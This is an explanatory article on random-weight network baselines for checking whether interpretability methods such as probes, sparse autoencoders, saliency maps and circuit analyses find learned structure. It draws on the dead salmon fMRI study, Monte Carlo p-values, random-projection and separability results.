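# Random-network baselines for judging whether interpretability methods find real structure

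## What a random-network baseline is and why interpretability needs one

A random-network baseline is the result of running an interpretability method on a neural network with random weights, for comparison with the result on a trained network. Interpretability research tries to work out what a neural network has learned and why it behaves as it does, often by examining the numbers inside it. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so if a method gives it almost the same score as the trained network, the score alone is poor evidence that the method has found something the trained network learned.

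Researchers often leave out this comparison. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) count missing baselines among the field's persistent problems. They find that simple comparisons, such as with random activations, are lacking, and argue that without them it is unclear whether a method has extracted anything meaningful.

### Weights, activations and training

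A neural network takes an input as a list of numbers, multiplies and adds those numbers using a large set of stored numbers (the weights), and applies a simple non-linear step, such as turning every negative result into zero. It then does the same again with the output. Each round is a layer. The numbers the network computes along the way are its activations, which change with the input while the weights stay the same. A random baseline replaces the weights and then examines the resulting activations.

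Engineers choose a network's architecture, meaning the number and size of its layers and how they connect, then set its weights to random numbers, a step called random initialization. Training repeatedly runs examples through the network, measures the error in its output, and adjusts every weight to reduce that error. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe the resulting models as snapshots of a process shaped by data, objectives, architecture and optimization. An untrained network is the snapshot at step zero, when the architecture is complete but the data have had no effect. Researchers can also create a re-randomized network by overwriting a trained network's weights with random numbers, often with the same mean and variance as the originals.

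Many of the networks in this literature are transformers, the architecture behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a token embedding for each, which is the vector, or list of numbers, that stands for the token when it enters the network. From then on every token has a running vector, the residual stream, which each layer reads from and adds to. A layer makes two additions. One comes from attention, which moves information between token positions, and the other from a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which transforms each position separately. If *h*(0) is the token embedding and *a* and *m* are the two additions, then after *L* layers, leaving aside some rescaling, the residual stream is

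*h*(*L*) = *h*(0) + [*a*(1) + *m*(1)] + … + [*a*(*L*) + *m*(*L*)].

The embedding is still the first term of the sum, whether the layers' weights are trained or random.

### The methods that need checking

A saliency map is a picture or list of scores meant to show which parts of an input mattered for the output. For an image classifier, the usual method computes how much a slight change to each pixel would change the output, and brightens the pixels that have a large effect.

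A probe is a small classifier or regression that predicts a property from a network's activations, such as whether a word is a noun or a review is favorable. The researcher trains it on labeled activations and tests it on held-out ones. High accuracy shows that the property can be read from the activations, but not that the network uses that property.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) address a different problem. A single unit of a network often responds to several unrelated things. One proposed reason is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. This is possible when few features are active at once. An SAE is a separate model trained to reconstruct the network's activations from a few active units out of a large set. These units are called latents, and people often interpret each one as a feature of the network. An active latent adds its own vector, called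 the decoder direction, to the reconstruction. Standard training minimizes the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the latents' total activity. The penalty keeps most latents inactive. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction reproduces.

A large SAE can have millions of latents, too many for people to label, so researchers use a language model to label them. The model reads passages where a latent is strongly active and briefly describes what they have in common. To test the description, researchers give a language model only that description and have it predict where the latent will be active in other text. The auto-interpretability score measures how accurate those predictions are.

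A circuit is a subset of a network's components said to carry out a particular behavior, such as continuing a repeated sequence. Researchers test this claim by disabling everything outside the proposed circuit to see whether the behavior survives, or by disabling the circuit to see whether the behavior goes away.

Causal abstraction, the most ambitious of these claims, is the claim that the network implements a specific simpler algorithm. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher hypothesizes that it first adds the first two and stores the subtotal in a certain place. The researcher runs the network on 1 + 2 + 3, but replaces the activations in that place with those from a run on 4 + 5 + 6. If the subtotal is stored there, it changes from 3 to 9, and the network should output 9 + 3 = 12. Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is how often the network's output matches the algorithm's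 across many such swaps.

All of these methods return something whatever network they run on. A saliency routine always draws a map, a probe always has an accuracy, and an SAE always produces a set of latents, a few of which will look meaningful to somebody. None of these methods has a built-in output that means "nothing here". To learn what a method returns when a structure is absent, someone has to run it on a system built to lack that structure. Statisticians call such a system a null model.

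### The dead salmon

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen as a stand-in for brain activity. It records a signal over time from each of the small boxes, or voxels, that make up the scanned volume. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009), Bennett, Baird and colleagues scanned a dead 18-inch salmon while giving it a task designed for people. They showed it photographs of humans in social situations and asked it to determine what emotion the person must have been feeling. Ten seconds of photographs alternated with twelve seconds of rest.

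They then used a common analysis, testing whether each voxel's signal differed between photographs and rest. They called a voxel active if chance alone would produce a difference that large less than once in a thousand times (p < 0.001). Sixteen of 8,064 voxels passed, including a cluster of 81 cubic millimeters inside the brain cavity. The journal version, which Bennett, Baird and colleagues published in 2010, adds a second, smaller cluster in the spinal column.

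The cause is the number of tests. A test with a one-in-a-thousand false alarm rate, run 8,064 times, should produce about eight false alarms. Sixteen is more than eight, but false alarms tend to cluster because neighboring voxels have correlated signals and the analysis blurs each voxel into the ones around it. Real brain regions also appear as clusters. At the same threshold, a full scan of about 130,000 voxels would give around 130 false alarms.

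Statisticians had long had corrections for this. One kind limits the probability of even a single false alarm across all the tests, and another limits the expected share of false alarms among the voxels that pass. Bennett and colleagues applied both, and no voxel passed, even when they raised the limits from 5% to 25%. The software that fMRI researchers used already included such corrections, but only 193 (74%) of the 260 relevant fMRI studies that the journal *NeuroImage* published in 2008 had used one. At one conference poster session, only 9 out of 42 had.

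The fish experiment taught statisticians nothing new, since anyone could have calculated the expected number of false alarms without running it. But it provided a case where every reader knew the right answer beforehand and the standard analysis got it wrong. The study later won an Ig Nobel Prize, and Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience* credited it with changing how people think about corrections in fMRI.

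### From the fish to the random network

Méloux and colleagues applied the term to AI in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a position paper that appeared in December 2025 and which they have since revised. They use "dead salmon" narrowly, for cases where a researcher runs a full analysis on a system known to contain no relevant mechanism and still gets an explanation. They distinguish this from the broader family of interpretability illusions, which includes any explanation that looks valid but doesn't reflect what the network computes.

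Their demonstration used BERT, a transformer language model from Google, with all its weights set randomly. They fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged the activations over each sentence. They then tested for correlations between the main directions of variation in each layer and the label "positive" or "negative". Some of the correlations passed the usual p < 0.05 threshold. A simple probe trained on the same network's layers also did better than chance, even though the network had learned nothing about sentiment.

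Those two results look alike but need different fixes. The correlations, like the fish result, come from running many tests without correcting for multiple comparisons. The correction was deliberately omitted here, and applying it should remove them. Méloux and colleagues call this the easy case. The hard cases are effects that are large relative to chance but not relative to a randomized network. Correcting for multiple comparisons won't remove these effects, because they aren't due to luck and would be much the same with new sentences and a new set of random weights.

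The salmon analogy is weaker here because no information about the photographs reached the fish's brain, whereas a random network does receive the sentence. Its layers scramble the sentence but don't erase it. A probe that reads sentiment out of a random network may therefore have found something real, and the problem is what people then claim about it.

### Three meanings of "real structure"

Méloux and colleagues distinguish structure that was already in the input from structure that the model computed. For random baselines, it helps to treat the architecture as a third source of structure, because a random network keeps its architecture.

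Some structure is already in the input data. For example, negative reviews contain words like "dreadful" more often than positive ones do. A program that only counted words could classify many reviews correctly without a neural network, and any network that preserves information about the words will also preserve this pattern.

A network's architecture gives its activations some structure even before training. A transformer's layers add to the residual stream rather than overwriting it, so a token's activations still resemble its embedding to some degree. Many image networks compute each activation from a small patch of neighboring pixels, so their activations follow the layout of the image.

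Training also produces structure. For example, a network that learns to treat "not dreadful at all" as mild praise has acquired something that was not in the word counts or the architecture.

A probe that beats guessing is consistent with any of these, but when a paper reports that a network "represents sentiment", most readers will take it to mean the third, that the network has learned about sentiment. Méloux and colleagues class this as a mismatch between the quantity measured and the claim. The researcher measured whether sentiment can be read from the activations but claims that the network computes it.

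### How the comparison changes the finding

In an invented example, a researcher has equal numbers of favorable and unfavorable reviews, so guessing gets 50% right. A probe on a trained network's activations gets 78% right. The researcher would naturally report that the probe beats chance by 28 points, which sounds as if the network has learned a good deal about sentiment.

Now the researcher takes a network with the same architecture and random weights, feeds it the same reviews, trains the same kind of probe, and gets 70%. The 28 points come apart:

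78 − 50 = (70 − 50) + (78 − 70), or 28 = 20 + 8.

Twenty of the 28 points were available before any training. They come from the reviews, the architecture, and whatever the probe itself could do with them. The trained network still scores 78%, but comparing it with an untrained network reduces the gain attributable to training from 28 points to 8.

The 8 points measure how much more the trained network offers this probe than an untrained one does. It would be a mistake to read them as the amount of sentiment information in the trained network. The probe still sorts 78% of reviews correctly, and somebody who just wants a working sentiment detector can rely on that figure alone. Méloux and colleagues give the same warning about grammatical information, much of which is already readable from the token embeddings and survives a pass through random layers.

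It is also reasonable to compare the two networks by the share of errors that training removes. The probe made 30 errors per 100 reviews on the random network and 22 on the trained one, so training removed a bit more than a quarter of the errors. That sounds like a larger improvement than "8 points", and the last few points may well be the hardest to gain because they come from reviews where counting words fails. Researchers need a significance test to tell whether the gap is larger than the ordinary variation between random networks, and the answer also depends on exactly which weights they randomized.

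## Kinds of random baseline and the question each one answers

What a random baseline can show depends on what it keeps from the trained network. Even a network with entirely random weights keeps the architecture, and researchers often keep more, such as the token embeddings or the overall size of the weights. If the randomized network scores as well as the trained one, a score that high doesn't require whatever the randomization destroyed. This undermines any claim that credits the score to the destroyed part.

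A baseline that keeps more of the original structure is usually harder to beat. *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026), a search for structure in models of gene activity, describes the choice of null model as one of its most consequential decisions. Its weakest baseline shuffles each feature of the models' internal vectors across genes, which destroys the geometry. A stricter one shuffles the labels that mark which genes regulate which, but only among pairs with similar levels of joint activity and similar numbers of connections. If the models had learned only that genes active together tend to regulate each other, they could beat the weak baseline but not the strict one.

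Researchers can randomize the network's weights, the data, the interpretability method itself, or the choice of which part of the network to examine.

### Randomizing the network's weights

| Baseline | What it keeps | What it destroys | Claim that a matching score undermines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial checkpoint | Architecture, starting weights | Everything training changed, including the size of the weights | Training produced this |
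| Fresh Gaussian weights | Architecture, usual starting scale | The same, plus the particular starting draw | Training produced this, whatever the starting draw |
| Weights matched in mean and variance | Architecture, approximate size of each weight matrix | The learned arrangement of the weights | The arrangement of the weights produced this |
| Matched weights, embeddings kept | The above, plus the learned word vectors | What the layers learned | The layers compute this |
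| One block reinitialized | Every other block | What that block learned | This block is needed |
| Weights permuted within a matrix | Every number in the matrix | Which weight connects which units | The method follows the computation, not just the weights' statistics |
| Partly trained checkpoint | Everything learned up to that point | Later learning | This arrived with a later ability |

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used several of these baselines in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They studied Pythia, a family of language models whose developers published the weights from before training as well as after it, so they could use the initial weights as one baseline. They also made re-randomized networks by replacing trained weights with random numbers from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, matched to the mean and variance of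 each weight matrix. One version replaced all the weights, while another kept the trained embeddings and the matrix that turns the final vector into word predictions.

A baseline that keeps the trained embeddings and randomizes the layers above them tests what those layers learned. Embeddings are also trained and hold a good deal of information about individual words, so if they were randomized too, the trained model could beat the baseline because of its embeddings alone. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues used this baseline to examine the claim that language models learn a map of the world. They kept the embeddings of a small Pythia model, randomized the layers above them 100 times, and predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations for their names.

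Reinitializing a layer can mean either giving it new random weights or restoring the random weights it had before training, so a paper that only reports having "reset layer 3" is ambiguous. Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, trained a small network to recognize handwritten digits and then tried both on one layer at a time. New random weights in any layer reduced accuracy to the level of guessing, but restoring the initial weights caused little loss in any layer except the first. Presumably the rest of the network had adapted to those initial weights during training and could still work with them.

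In residual networks, whose layers add to a running total as a transformer's do, blocks that tolerated being reset to their starting weights also tolerated new random weights. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the running total carries the signal past the random block. They also found that resetting all the individually dispensable layers at once left a network that did not work well.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) mainly randomized layers cumulatively, starting at the output and adding one layer at a time until no learned weights remained. They also randomized single layers. The cumulative procedure shows how much of the network must be randomized before an explanation changes, which a single comparison with a fully random network can't show.

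Permuting weights gives a stricter control than drawing new ones. Kumar and Najan (2026), in *When Can a Rewiring Control Test LLM Weight Readers?*, needed one because they were testing whether language models can predict a small network's outputs by reading its weights. A model might do this by working through the computation, or it might recognize telltale statistics of the weights. Fresh random numbers change both the statistics and the computation, so they can't separate the two. Kumar and Najan instead shuffled the columns of the final weight matrix *W*. If *P* is the shuffle, then

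(*WP*)(*WP*)ᵀ = *WPP*ᵀ*W*ᵀ = *WW*ᵀ,

which means that the matrix keeps its singular values (how strongly it stretches vectors in different directions) as well as all its entries. But each hidden unit now feeds the output through another unit's weights, so the network computes something else. If the researcher shuffles the hidden units' incoming weights and biases to match, the two shuffles cancel and the network computes exactly what it did before. That version is useless as a null model, though it's a good test of consistency.

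Their experiments also show that a control can be uninformative when there is no working shortcut to rule out. On 24 tiny networks, a frontier model requested as GPT-6.1 Sol scored 100% both before and after the shuffle, but predictors that used only the preserved statistics were near chance even on the original networks. Kumar and Najan then built networks where a shortcut gave the right answer 94.8% of the time. On inputs whose answer the shuffle had changed, the shortcut gave the new answer only 5.7% of the time, while an open model, Qwen3.8-27B, gave it 90.6% of the time. This control could have caught a model using the shortcut, so Qwen's result is some evidence that it was following the computation.

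A partly trained checkpoint can show whether a method's score rises at the same time as the ability it is meant to explain. Suppose a model can't continue repeated sequences until step 1,000 of training, but the method's score for the supposed mechanism reaches its final level by step 500. The score must then reflect something the model learned earlier or never had to learn.

### Why the size of the weights matters

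Two random networks can behave very differently if one has larger weights. In a transformer, layers with larger weights add larger vectors to the token embedding in the residual stream.

Take an embedding of length 10 and a network with six layers, which makes twelve additions. If the additions point in random directions, they are nearly perpendicular to the embedding and to one another, since there are so many dimensions, and Pythagoras' theorem gives the length of their sum. Twelve additions of length 1 sum to a vector of length √12, or about 3.5. The cosine similarity between the final stream and the embedding, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular, is then

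10 / √(100 + 12) ≈ 0.94.

With additions of length 5, their sum has length √300, or about 17.3, and the similarity drops to 10 / √(100 + 300) = 0.5. Neither network has learned anything, but the first leaves the word's own vector almost intact, while the additions in the second change it substantially. Small weights also make attention average almost evenly over the available tokens, while large ones can concentrate it on a few.

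Training can change the size of the weights a lot, so an initial checkpoint differs from a trained network in scale as well as in what the weights encode. Drawing random weights with the same mean and variance as each trained matrix removes most of the difference in scale. The squares of *n* weights sum to *n*(mean² + variance), so the matrix's norm, the square root of that sum, stays about the same. Some difference remains because a trained matrix may stretch a few directions much more than the rest, while a matrix of independent random entries stretches them more evenly.

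Heap and colleagues found that their re-randomized networks resembled the trained ones more closely than the initial checkpoints did, most clearly in the total activity of the SAE latents in larger models. They suspect that weight norms are the reason but did not test this separately. If they are right, a trained network could beat its initial checkpoint just because its weights have grown, which is a real effect of training but not what people usually mean by a learned feature. The initial checkpoint is still the right comparison for measuring everything that training changed. A norm-matched network still reflects some training, because the scale of each matrix comes from the trained model.

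### Randomizing the data

Heap and colleagues also ran a control that kept all of the trained layers but replaced a token's embedding with a new random vector every time the token appeared, so "the" entered the network as a different vector at each occurrence. This destroys any consistent link between words and activations, so a description of a latent in terms of words should predict nothing. A high auto-interpretability score would have meant that the scoring procedure was broken, but the scores were near chance. This baseline is much easier to beat than a random network, where each word still has its own vector.

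Shuffling labels is the oldest control of this kind. The researcher keeps the activations and randomly reassigns the labels, so some favorable reviews are labeled unfavorable and vice versa. This preserves the number of each label but breaks the association between labels and activations. The control tests whether there is any association at all, but it can't show that the network learned it, because a random network's activations may also be associated with the real labels. In the invented film review example, the probe would fall to about 50% on shuffled labels with either network, which wouldn't explain why it reached 70% on the random network with the real labels.

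*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of probing, describes a control task by Hewitt and Liang in which each word has an arbitrary label, so a probe can succeed only by memorizing the labels. The task keeps the identity of the words but discards the linguistic property. A probe that does well on it has enough capacity to memorize, which undermines the claim that its accuracy on the real task reflects what is in the activations. Belinkov notes that it's less clear how to build such a task for properties of whole sentences.

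Both of these controls change the labels after the network is trained, whereas Adebayo and colleagues changed them before. They shuffled the labels of an image dataset and trained a network until it predicted the shuffled labels for more than 95% of the training images, which it could do only by memorizing them. On new images it did no better than guessing. This network saw the same images as a network trained on the true labels and went through the same kind of training, but it couldn't learn the real relation between images and labels. If a saliency method produces the same map for both networks, the map can't be explaining that relation.

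Belinkov also describes a control that Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy designed to test whether a network learns a property because its task requires it. They altered the training data so that the property had the same value in every example, which made it useless for the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from a network trained on this data. A successful probe therefore doesn't show that even a trained network needed the property for its task.

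### Randomizing the method

Researchers can randomize some of an interpretability method's own parameters while leaving the trained network unchanged. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) reports three versions of this baseline. In the first, the decoder directions were random and fixed, while the encoder, which computes how active each latent is, was trained. In the second, the encoder's weights were random and fixed, so chance largely determined which inputs activated each latent, and only the thresholds and the decoder were trained. In the third, the decoder directions could change during training, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction, which means staying within about 37 degrees of it.

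These versions keep the network, its activations and the SAE's size, but remove some or most of what the SAE would have learned. If a frozen SAE scores as well as an ordinary one, we can't conclude from the score that the ordinary one discovered the network's own features. This comparison doesn't test whether the network has features, because both SAEs take the same trained activations as input.

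Random directions can also come from different distributions. Korznikov and colleagues drew some uniformly and others from a distribution with the same covariance as the activations, which favors the directions in which the activations vary most. The covariance-matched directions contain some information about the network, so a method has to do more than find high-variance directions to beat them.

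### Randomizing the choice of component

Some claims are about a particular part of the network, such as a direction that represents sentiment or a circuit that continues repeated sequences. The natural baseline for these claims is another part of the same trained network, chosen at random. If adding a random direction of the same length to the activations changes the output just as much, the effect is not specific to the original direction.

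*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) compares a proposed circuit with 100 random circuits, each built by tracing random paths from the network's input to its output until it has enough connections. To pass, the proposed circuit must reproduce the model's behavior better than at least 90% of all circuits built this way, at a 5% significance level, which requires beating at least 96 of the 100 drawn. The test becomes harder as the random circuits get larger, because a large random circuit may contain the whole proposed circuit.

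The result also depends on where the random circuits come from. One of the circuits they tested predicts the next argument name in the documentation of a Python function. Removing it did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size from the rest of the model, but not more than removing one drawn from the whole model. Saying that this circuit is "better than random" therefore means little without saying how the random circuits were sampled.

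Méloux and colleagues also list random rotations, which multiply every activation vector by the same random orthogonal matrix. A rotation preserves all lengths, distances and angles but mixes the individual units, so it can help refute a claim that single units are meaningful. It is no use for testing an ordinary linear probe, because rotating the probe's weights to match gives the same accuracy as before.

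### The Monte Carlo test

Random networks vary, so one of them isn't enough. The Monte Carlo test compares the trained network with many. The researcher runs the method on the trained network and records the score, then draws *B* random networks and repeats the whole analysis on each, including training a new probe or SAE where the method uses one. The p-value is

*p* = (1 + number of null scores at least as high as the observed one) / (*B* + 1).

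The formula follows from supposing that the trained network's score comes from the same distribution as the random networks' scores. The trained network's score is then equally likely to hold any rank among the *B* + 1 scores. The chance that it is the highest is 1/(*B* + 1), and the chance that at most *b* of the others equal or exceed it is (*b* + 1)/(*B* + 1).

With *B* = 20 random networks, a trained network that beats all of them gets *p* = 1/21, or about 0.048. If one random network matches it, *p* rises to 2/21, or about 0.095, so the trained network has to beat all 20 to meet the usual threshold of 0.05. With *B* = 100, beating every random network gives *p* = 1/101, or about 0.0099. Four random networks can match or beat the trained one and *p* is still 5/101, or about 0.0495, but a fifth raises it to about 0.059. Drawing more random networks allows smaller p-values and makes the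 test depend less on a single one that happens to score well.

Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, show why the 1s are needed. Without them, the p-value is the plain proportion of random networks that did as well. With *B* = 20, that proportion is at or below 0.05 whenever zero or one of the random networks reaches the observed score, which happens by chance 2/21 of the time, so the false alarm rate is 9.5% instead of 5%. For tests that shuffle labels, *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) explains the extra 1 in another way, as counting the original, unshuffled arrangement among the permutations.

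The error gets worse with many tests. Phipson and Smyth give an example from genetics with 30,000 genes and 1,000 permutations for each. Even if no gene has any real effect, about 30 will get a plain proportion of exactly zero, and a p-value of zero passes any correction for multiple comparisons. Someone who tests 30,000 SAE latents one at a time has the same problem. The proper formula avoids the zeros, but the researcher would need about 600,000 random draws to get any latent past a simple correction for 30,000 tests.

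A solution that takes less computation is to test only the best result. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) describes a test of this kind, which repeatedly shuffles the labels on two groups of examples. For each shuffle, it finds the largest difference in average activity between the groups across all latents. It then compares the largest difference under the real labels with these maxima. The test accounts for the search through many latents because it searches the shuffled data in the same way. It uses raw differences because dividing each one by its variability made the shuffled data look more impressive than the real data.

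Saliency maps need one more step because they are pictures. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), a study of explanations for a weather-forecasting network, randomized the network with five different seeds (starting points for the random numbers). It compared the trained network's maps with the random networks' maps, the random maps with one another, and both kinds with the input. A correlation of 0.4 between a trained and a random map would be hard to judge on its own. If random maps also correlate with one another at 0.4, the trained map is no more different from them than they are from one another. If all the maps resemble the input, that could explain the correlations.

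### Significance and effect size

The p-value depends only on how many random networks reach the trained network's score, not on how far below it the others fall. A trained network that scores higher than all 100 random ones gets *p* = 0.0099 whether the gap is a tenth of a point or 20 points. Brain researchers face the same choice between a p-value and a normalized measurement when they compare maps of neural connections with randomized versions. *A simulated annealing algorithm for randomizing weighted networks* distinguishes using the randomized versions for statistical inference, which gives the p-value, from using them as a benchmark to normalize the measurement.

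One common effect size, *Z*, is the gap between the observed score and the average null score, divided by the standard deviation of the null scores. It can also mislead. In the experiment with place names, Méloux and colleagues report a *Z* of about 25 for the trained model's final layers against the random ones. But the random networks already explained about 38% of the variation in the places' coordinates at the last layer, and the trained layers explained only slightly more. *Z* is large because the random networks' scores barely differed from one another. The gap in explained variation is a better measure of how much the layers learned about geography.

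A non-significant result doesn't show that the effect is zero. When Méloux and colleagues ran the test on sentiment in BERT with *B* = 100, no layer of the trained model was significantly better than the random ones, but the gap grew in the later layers.

### Matched references and permutation nulls

In *Language, Not Code Abstraction*, Parra (2026) trained 25 small language models on English stories or computer code and used their activations to predict people's brain responses to language. Three more models had random weights. Parra describes the random models as a matched reference and "not a permutation null", and warns that their score is not a chance level.

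The null hypothesis in a permutation test is that the labels are unrelated to the data. If that's true, every reassignment of the labels was as likely as the real one, and the shuffled scores show what chance produces. A comparison with random networks has no such guarantee, because nobody thinks the trained network is a random draw, and the researcher has to choose what kind of random network to use. Giving the random networks larger weights or trained embeddings would change the null scores, and perhaps the p-value, even if the trained network and the data stayed the same.

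The random-weight models in Parra's study also had non-random parts, including a tokenizer built from real text and code, the full transformer architecture, and a regression fitted to the brain data. On one set of 243 sentences, their predictions had an average correlation of 0.064 with the measured responses, whereas true chance would give about zero. The models trained on code reached 0.069 and those trained on English reached 0.122. Code training therefore added almost nothing over the random-weight models, though it would look useful if the baseline were zero.

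Having only three random networks limited what Parra could conclude about English. All five English models beat all three random ones. There are 56 ways to choose which five of eight models take the top places, so a two-sided rank test gives 2/56, or *p* = 0.036. A comparison of the averages, which accounts for the uncertainty in estimating variation from three random networks, gave *p* = 0.145 after correction for the study's twelve comparisons. The English models scored nearly twice as high as the random ones, but the evidence for a difference is weak. More random networks, which need no training, would have reduced the uncertainty.

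A small p-value in such a comparison means that the score would be unusual for a random network of the chosen kind. It isn't the probability that the trained network learned nothing, and it doesn't identify what raised the score or show that the method's explanation is correct. If only one trained network was tested, it is also weak evidence of what another training run would produce. Méloux and colleagues write that if the randomization covers all the weights, "no dead salmon artifacts can remain". This is a little too strong, because at a threshold of 0.05 about one random network in twenty will still pass.

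## Why untrained networks carry readable structure

A random network can score well because its layers keep most of the input's information in a form that simple methods can read. A random layer can even make a property easier to read than it was in the input. Both effects come from the architecture and the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, so they require no learning.

### Random projections roughly preserve distances

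Multiplying vectors by a matrix of random numbers sounds destructive, but if the output has enough dimensions, the distances between the vectors barely change. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, from 1984, makes this precise. For any *n* points and any error ε between 0 and 1, there is a linear map *f* into *k* dimensions such that

(1 − ε)‖*x* − *y*‖² ≤ ‖*f*(*x*) − *f*(*y*)‖² ≤ (1 + ε)‖*x* − *y*‖²

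for every pair of points *x* and *y*, provided that *k* is large enough. *Lecture notes on high-dimensional data* (2021) gives a version in which *f* multiplies by a matrix of independent Gaussian numbers and divides by √*k*. That is much like a freshly initialized layer before its non-linear step.

Each output coordinate of the difference *x* − *y* is a randomly weighted sum of the entries of *x* − *y*. The square of this sum is, on average, the squared distance between the points. Averaging *k* such squares estimates the squared distance with a typical relative error of √(2/*k*). The chance of a large error for any one pair shrinks exponentially as *k* grows, and *n* points form only about *n*²/2 pairs, so *k* only has to grow with the logarithm of *n* to keep the error small for every pair.

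Rojo and Nguyen (2010), in *Improving the Johnson-Lindenstrauss Lemma*, start from the bound *k* ≥ 24 ln *n* / (3ε² − 2ε³) and show that at least 13% fewer dimensions will do. For 10,000 word vectors and ε = 0.2, the original bound gives

*k* ≥ (24 × 9.21) / (3 × 0.04 − 2 × 0.008) ≈ 221.05 / 0.104 ≈ 2,126.

A random map to 2,126 dimensions can keep all of the nearly 50 million distances within about 11% of their original values, and a typical distance changes by about 1.5%. The formula doesn't depend on how many dimensions the vectors started with.

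In the classical proof, this *k* only ensures that a single random draw succeeds with probability at least 1/*n*, and a random network gets just one draw. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) notes that a slightly larger *k* makes success on the first draw very likely. In the example, 3,189 dimensions, about the width of a large language model's residual stream, cut the chance of failure to at most 1 in 10,000. Training could not do much better in the worst case, because *Optimality of the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma* (Larsen and Nelson, 2016) proved that for some sets of points every map, linear or not, needs a number of dimensions proportional to (log *n*)/ε².

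The result can be stronger for a linear probe. Suppose a probe reads a property from the input *x* by computing *v* · *x*. If a layer multiplies *x* by a square random matrix *W*, then *W* is invertible with probability 1, and a probe with weights (*W*⁻¹)ᵀ*v* gets the same number from *Wx*. So a random linear layer that doesn't reduce the vector's dimension loses no linearly readable information. Distances matter more when the layer reduces the dimension, or when the researcher penalizes large probe weights, since *W* may have shrunk the useful direction and the probe would need larger weights to compensate.

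### Random non-linear layers make more labelings separable

A linear layer can't make a property readable to a linear probe if it wasn't already, but a non-linear layer can. Take the points (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and label each by whether its two coordinates have the same sign. No straight line separates the two classes. Now pass the points through one unit that has random weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and squares its result. Every coordinate squares to 1, so the output is

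(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂)² = *w*₁² + *w*₂² + 2*w*₁*w*₂*x*₁*x*₂.

The product *x*₁*x*₂ is 1 when the signs match and −1 when they differ. With weights of 0.5 and −1.2, the unit outputs 0.49 for one class and 2.89 for the other, so a probe can separate the classes with a single threshold. Any other nonzero weights would also work.

The information theorist Thomas Cover worked out in 1965 how separability depends on the number of dimensions. Of the 2^*N* ways to sort *N* points into two classes, the number that a flat boundary through the origin can separate in *d* dimensions is

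*C*(*N*, *d*) = 2 × [(*N*−1 choose 0) + (*N*−1 choose 1) + … + (*N*−1 choose *d*−1)],

provided the points have no special alignment. For 20 points in 5 dimensions, this is 10,072 out of 1,048,576 labelings, or about 1%. In 10 dimensions it is exactly half, and in 20 dimensions it is all of them. A random linear layer can't raise these odds, because points that span five dimensions still span at most five after a matrix multiplication. A wide random layer with a non-linear step can spread them over many more.

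Machine-learning researchers use the readable structure in untrained networks in a technique called random features. They fix a random non-linear layer and train only a linear classifier on its output, which is the same procedure as probing an untrained network.

How wide the random layer has to be depends on the data. *Randomly Initialized One-Layer Neural Networks Make Data Linearly Separable* (2022) proves that for *n* points in a fixed number of dimensions, a width proportional to log *n* is enough, with probability 1 − 1/*n*. *The Separation Capacity of Random Neural Networks* (2021) has a related result for two random layers. But in the worst case, the widths in both results grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, as Xu, Yaras and colleagues (2025), in *Linearly Separable Features in Shallow Nonlinear Networks*, point out. They get a much smaller width by assuming that the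 data have a simple shape, with each of two classes lying in its own flat *r*-dimensional subspace. A random layer that squares its outputs then separates the classes with probability at least 1 − δ if its width is of order

(*r*³ / sin²θ) × log(*r*/δ),

where θ is the smallest angle between the subspaces. The number of pixels doesn't appear. Xu and colleagues estimate that a class of photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset has an *r* on the order of 10, although each photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, which suggests a width in the thousands.

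They tested this on 10,000 images from CIFAR-10 and 10,000 from Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. With roughly 2,000 to 4,000 random units, a linear classifier labeled the images almost perfectly. But it had trained on those same images, and Cover's count shows that thousands of features can fit a lot of labels whether or not the labels mean anything. The classifier can do well on new images only if the labels also follow some regularity that the random features retain. It did label new points correctly on artificial data that lay exactly in subspaces.

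Xu and colleagues also found that if the first layer's features were linearly separable before training, they remained separable throughout training. A probe on that layer could score 100% at every checkpoint, in which case its accuracy wouldn't reflect anything that training changed.

### What the architecture passes on

In an untrained transformer, residual connections do the most to preserve each token's identity, because small random weights barely change its embedding. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (Li, Tong and colleagues, 2026) explains that attention in an untrained transformer is almost even because the attention scores are all close to zero. Each attention layer therefore adds roughly a transformed average of the tokens it can see, which works as a crude word count. A probe at any position can read the current word fairly well and the surrounding words less clearly. This may be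 enough to detect a review containing "dreadful", though it contains little information about word order.

The MLPs work against this by pulling different inputs together. A unit that turns negative results into zero, called a ReLU, never outputs a negative number, so even unrelated inputs produce hidden vectors that point in partly the same direction. For two independent Gaussian inputs, the average product of a ReLU's outputs is 1/(2π) and the average square is 1/2, so the expected cosine similarity is

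(1/(2π)) / (1/2) = 1/π ≈ 0.32.

Li and colleagues prove that in a plain stack of such layers the similarity approaches 1 with depth, so the network gradually loses information about its input. Adding residual connections and normalization slowed this loss considerably, which they attribute to the residual connections preserving differences between inputs.

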